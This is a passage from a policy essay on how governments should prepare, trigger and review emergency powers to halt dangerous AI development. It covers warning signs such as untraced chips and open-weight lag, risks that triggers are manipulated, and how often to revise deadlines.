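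The last objection is that emergency powers may outlive the emergency. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms frightening in itself. He is less worried about domestic regulators, since an aviation authority can certify aircraft without building any. But no neutral body exists to regulate AI across countries, so whoever approves AI could also hold the power that comes from owning it.

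An expiry date makes it less likely that powers persist. Finke proposes that a treaty limiting AI run for five years. If the members had not agreed on conditions for relaxing it by then, they could extend it by two years or end it. But he notes that with a fixed end date, everyone with a stake in the decision also knows when to lobby. A government that put a similar limit on its preparatory powers would need to schedule the renewal vote well before the window was likely to close, or it might have to rebuild the option with no time left.

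Most of these objections apply to using an option early rather than to preparing it. The objection about persistent power applies to both, because a registry of chips or a programme of interviews with researchers can be abused even if no government ever orders a shutdown. The case for preparing early is therefore good for cheap measures that collect little information about individuals, and weaker for intrusive ones.

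### Signs to watch

Barnett gives no numerical thresholds at which governments should act, and he warns that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Governments can still watch for signs that their deadline has moved. The triggers in this table are illustrative.

| Sign | Trigger | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Untraced chips | The estimate rises by 250,000 in a year | A correction to the data can be larger than the rise, and scattered chips may pose little danger |
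| Compute per capability | A dangerous model needs less than 32 times the compute that the largest undetected site can deliver | Secret projects publish nothing, and models tuned to a benchmark can look more capable than they are |
| Open-weight lag | The shortest credible estimate falls below the time needed to detect a capability and deploy a defence | Benchmark tuning makes the lag look shorter, and a stolen copy can make it irrelevant |
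| Detection delay | Detection in a drill or real incident uses up more than half the time available for the whole response | Nobody can time an incident that nobody has found, and staff who expect a drill react faster |
| Cost of monitoring | A pilot project costs 1.7 times as much as planned | The price leaves out exposed secrets, and a government that dislikes inspections may exaggerate it |

The second trigger shows how to set a threshold. A warning is useful only if it comes at least one lead time before the window closes. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of r each year and the lead time is L years, the warning must come while such a model still needs at least r^L times the compute the hidden site can deliver. For a lead time of 1.5 years, that multiple is about 5 if the compute needed falls threefold each year, 32 if it falls tenfold, and 89 if it falls twentyfold.

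The figure of 1.7 comes from Gan's model of a mutual pause. With his other assumptions unchanged, if monitoring cost more than about 1.7 times what he assumed, the two countries could not agree on enough of it even on the first day.

Some of these triggers may already have been met. The open-weight lag for cyberattacks is 4 to 7 months, so a government that needs 8 months to detect a capability and deploy a defence is already too slow. It should shorten those 8 months rather than loosen the trigger. Each trigger should therefore come with an agreed response. For example, a rise in untraced chips could start a search for them, and a failed drill could require another within three months.

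People will also try to influence the signs. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to meet a treaty's conditions for relaxing its limits, whether or not AI has become safer. He also notes that if a treaty lifted its limits only after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. People could manipulate triggers for action in the same way, so the organisation that measures a sign should not stand to gain from the result. Using several signs with separate data sources would make manipulation harder.

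### How often to revise the date

The review schedule should match how fast each input can change. Quarterly reviews would suit the open-weight lag and the count of untraced chips. A yearly review of the lag would be too slow, because a capability could appear in a closed model and spread to open ones between reviews. Estimates of algorithmic progress are noisier, so a review every six months is probably enough. Officials could measure the lead time in a drill once a year, and again whenever the law or the responsible agency changes. Any trigger that fires should prompt an immediate review.

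Frequent reviews can postpone a deadline indefinitely. Cleo's forecast has a constant hazard rate, so each time she repeats it, the chance of closure takes another 4.8 years to reach 20 percent, and the latest start is again 3.3 years away. A government that recalculated its deadline from her forecast every year would never reach it. After ten years, it would have run a 37 percent risk of losing the option without ever appearing to exceed its 20 percent limit.

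The government should keep the original deadline unless it has a specific reason to change it. New evidence about chips, algorithms or the lead time is a good reason. The fact that the window still seems open is a good reason only if somebody would have noticed it closing. Each review should record the old date, the new date and the evidence for the change, so officials can see whether they are learning something or just postponing the decision.
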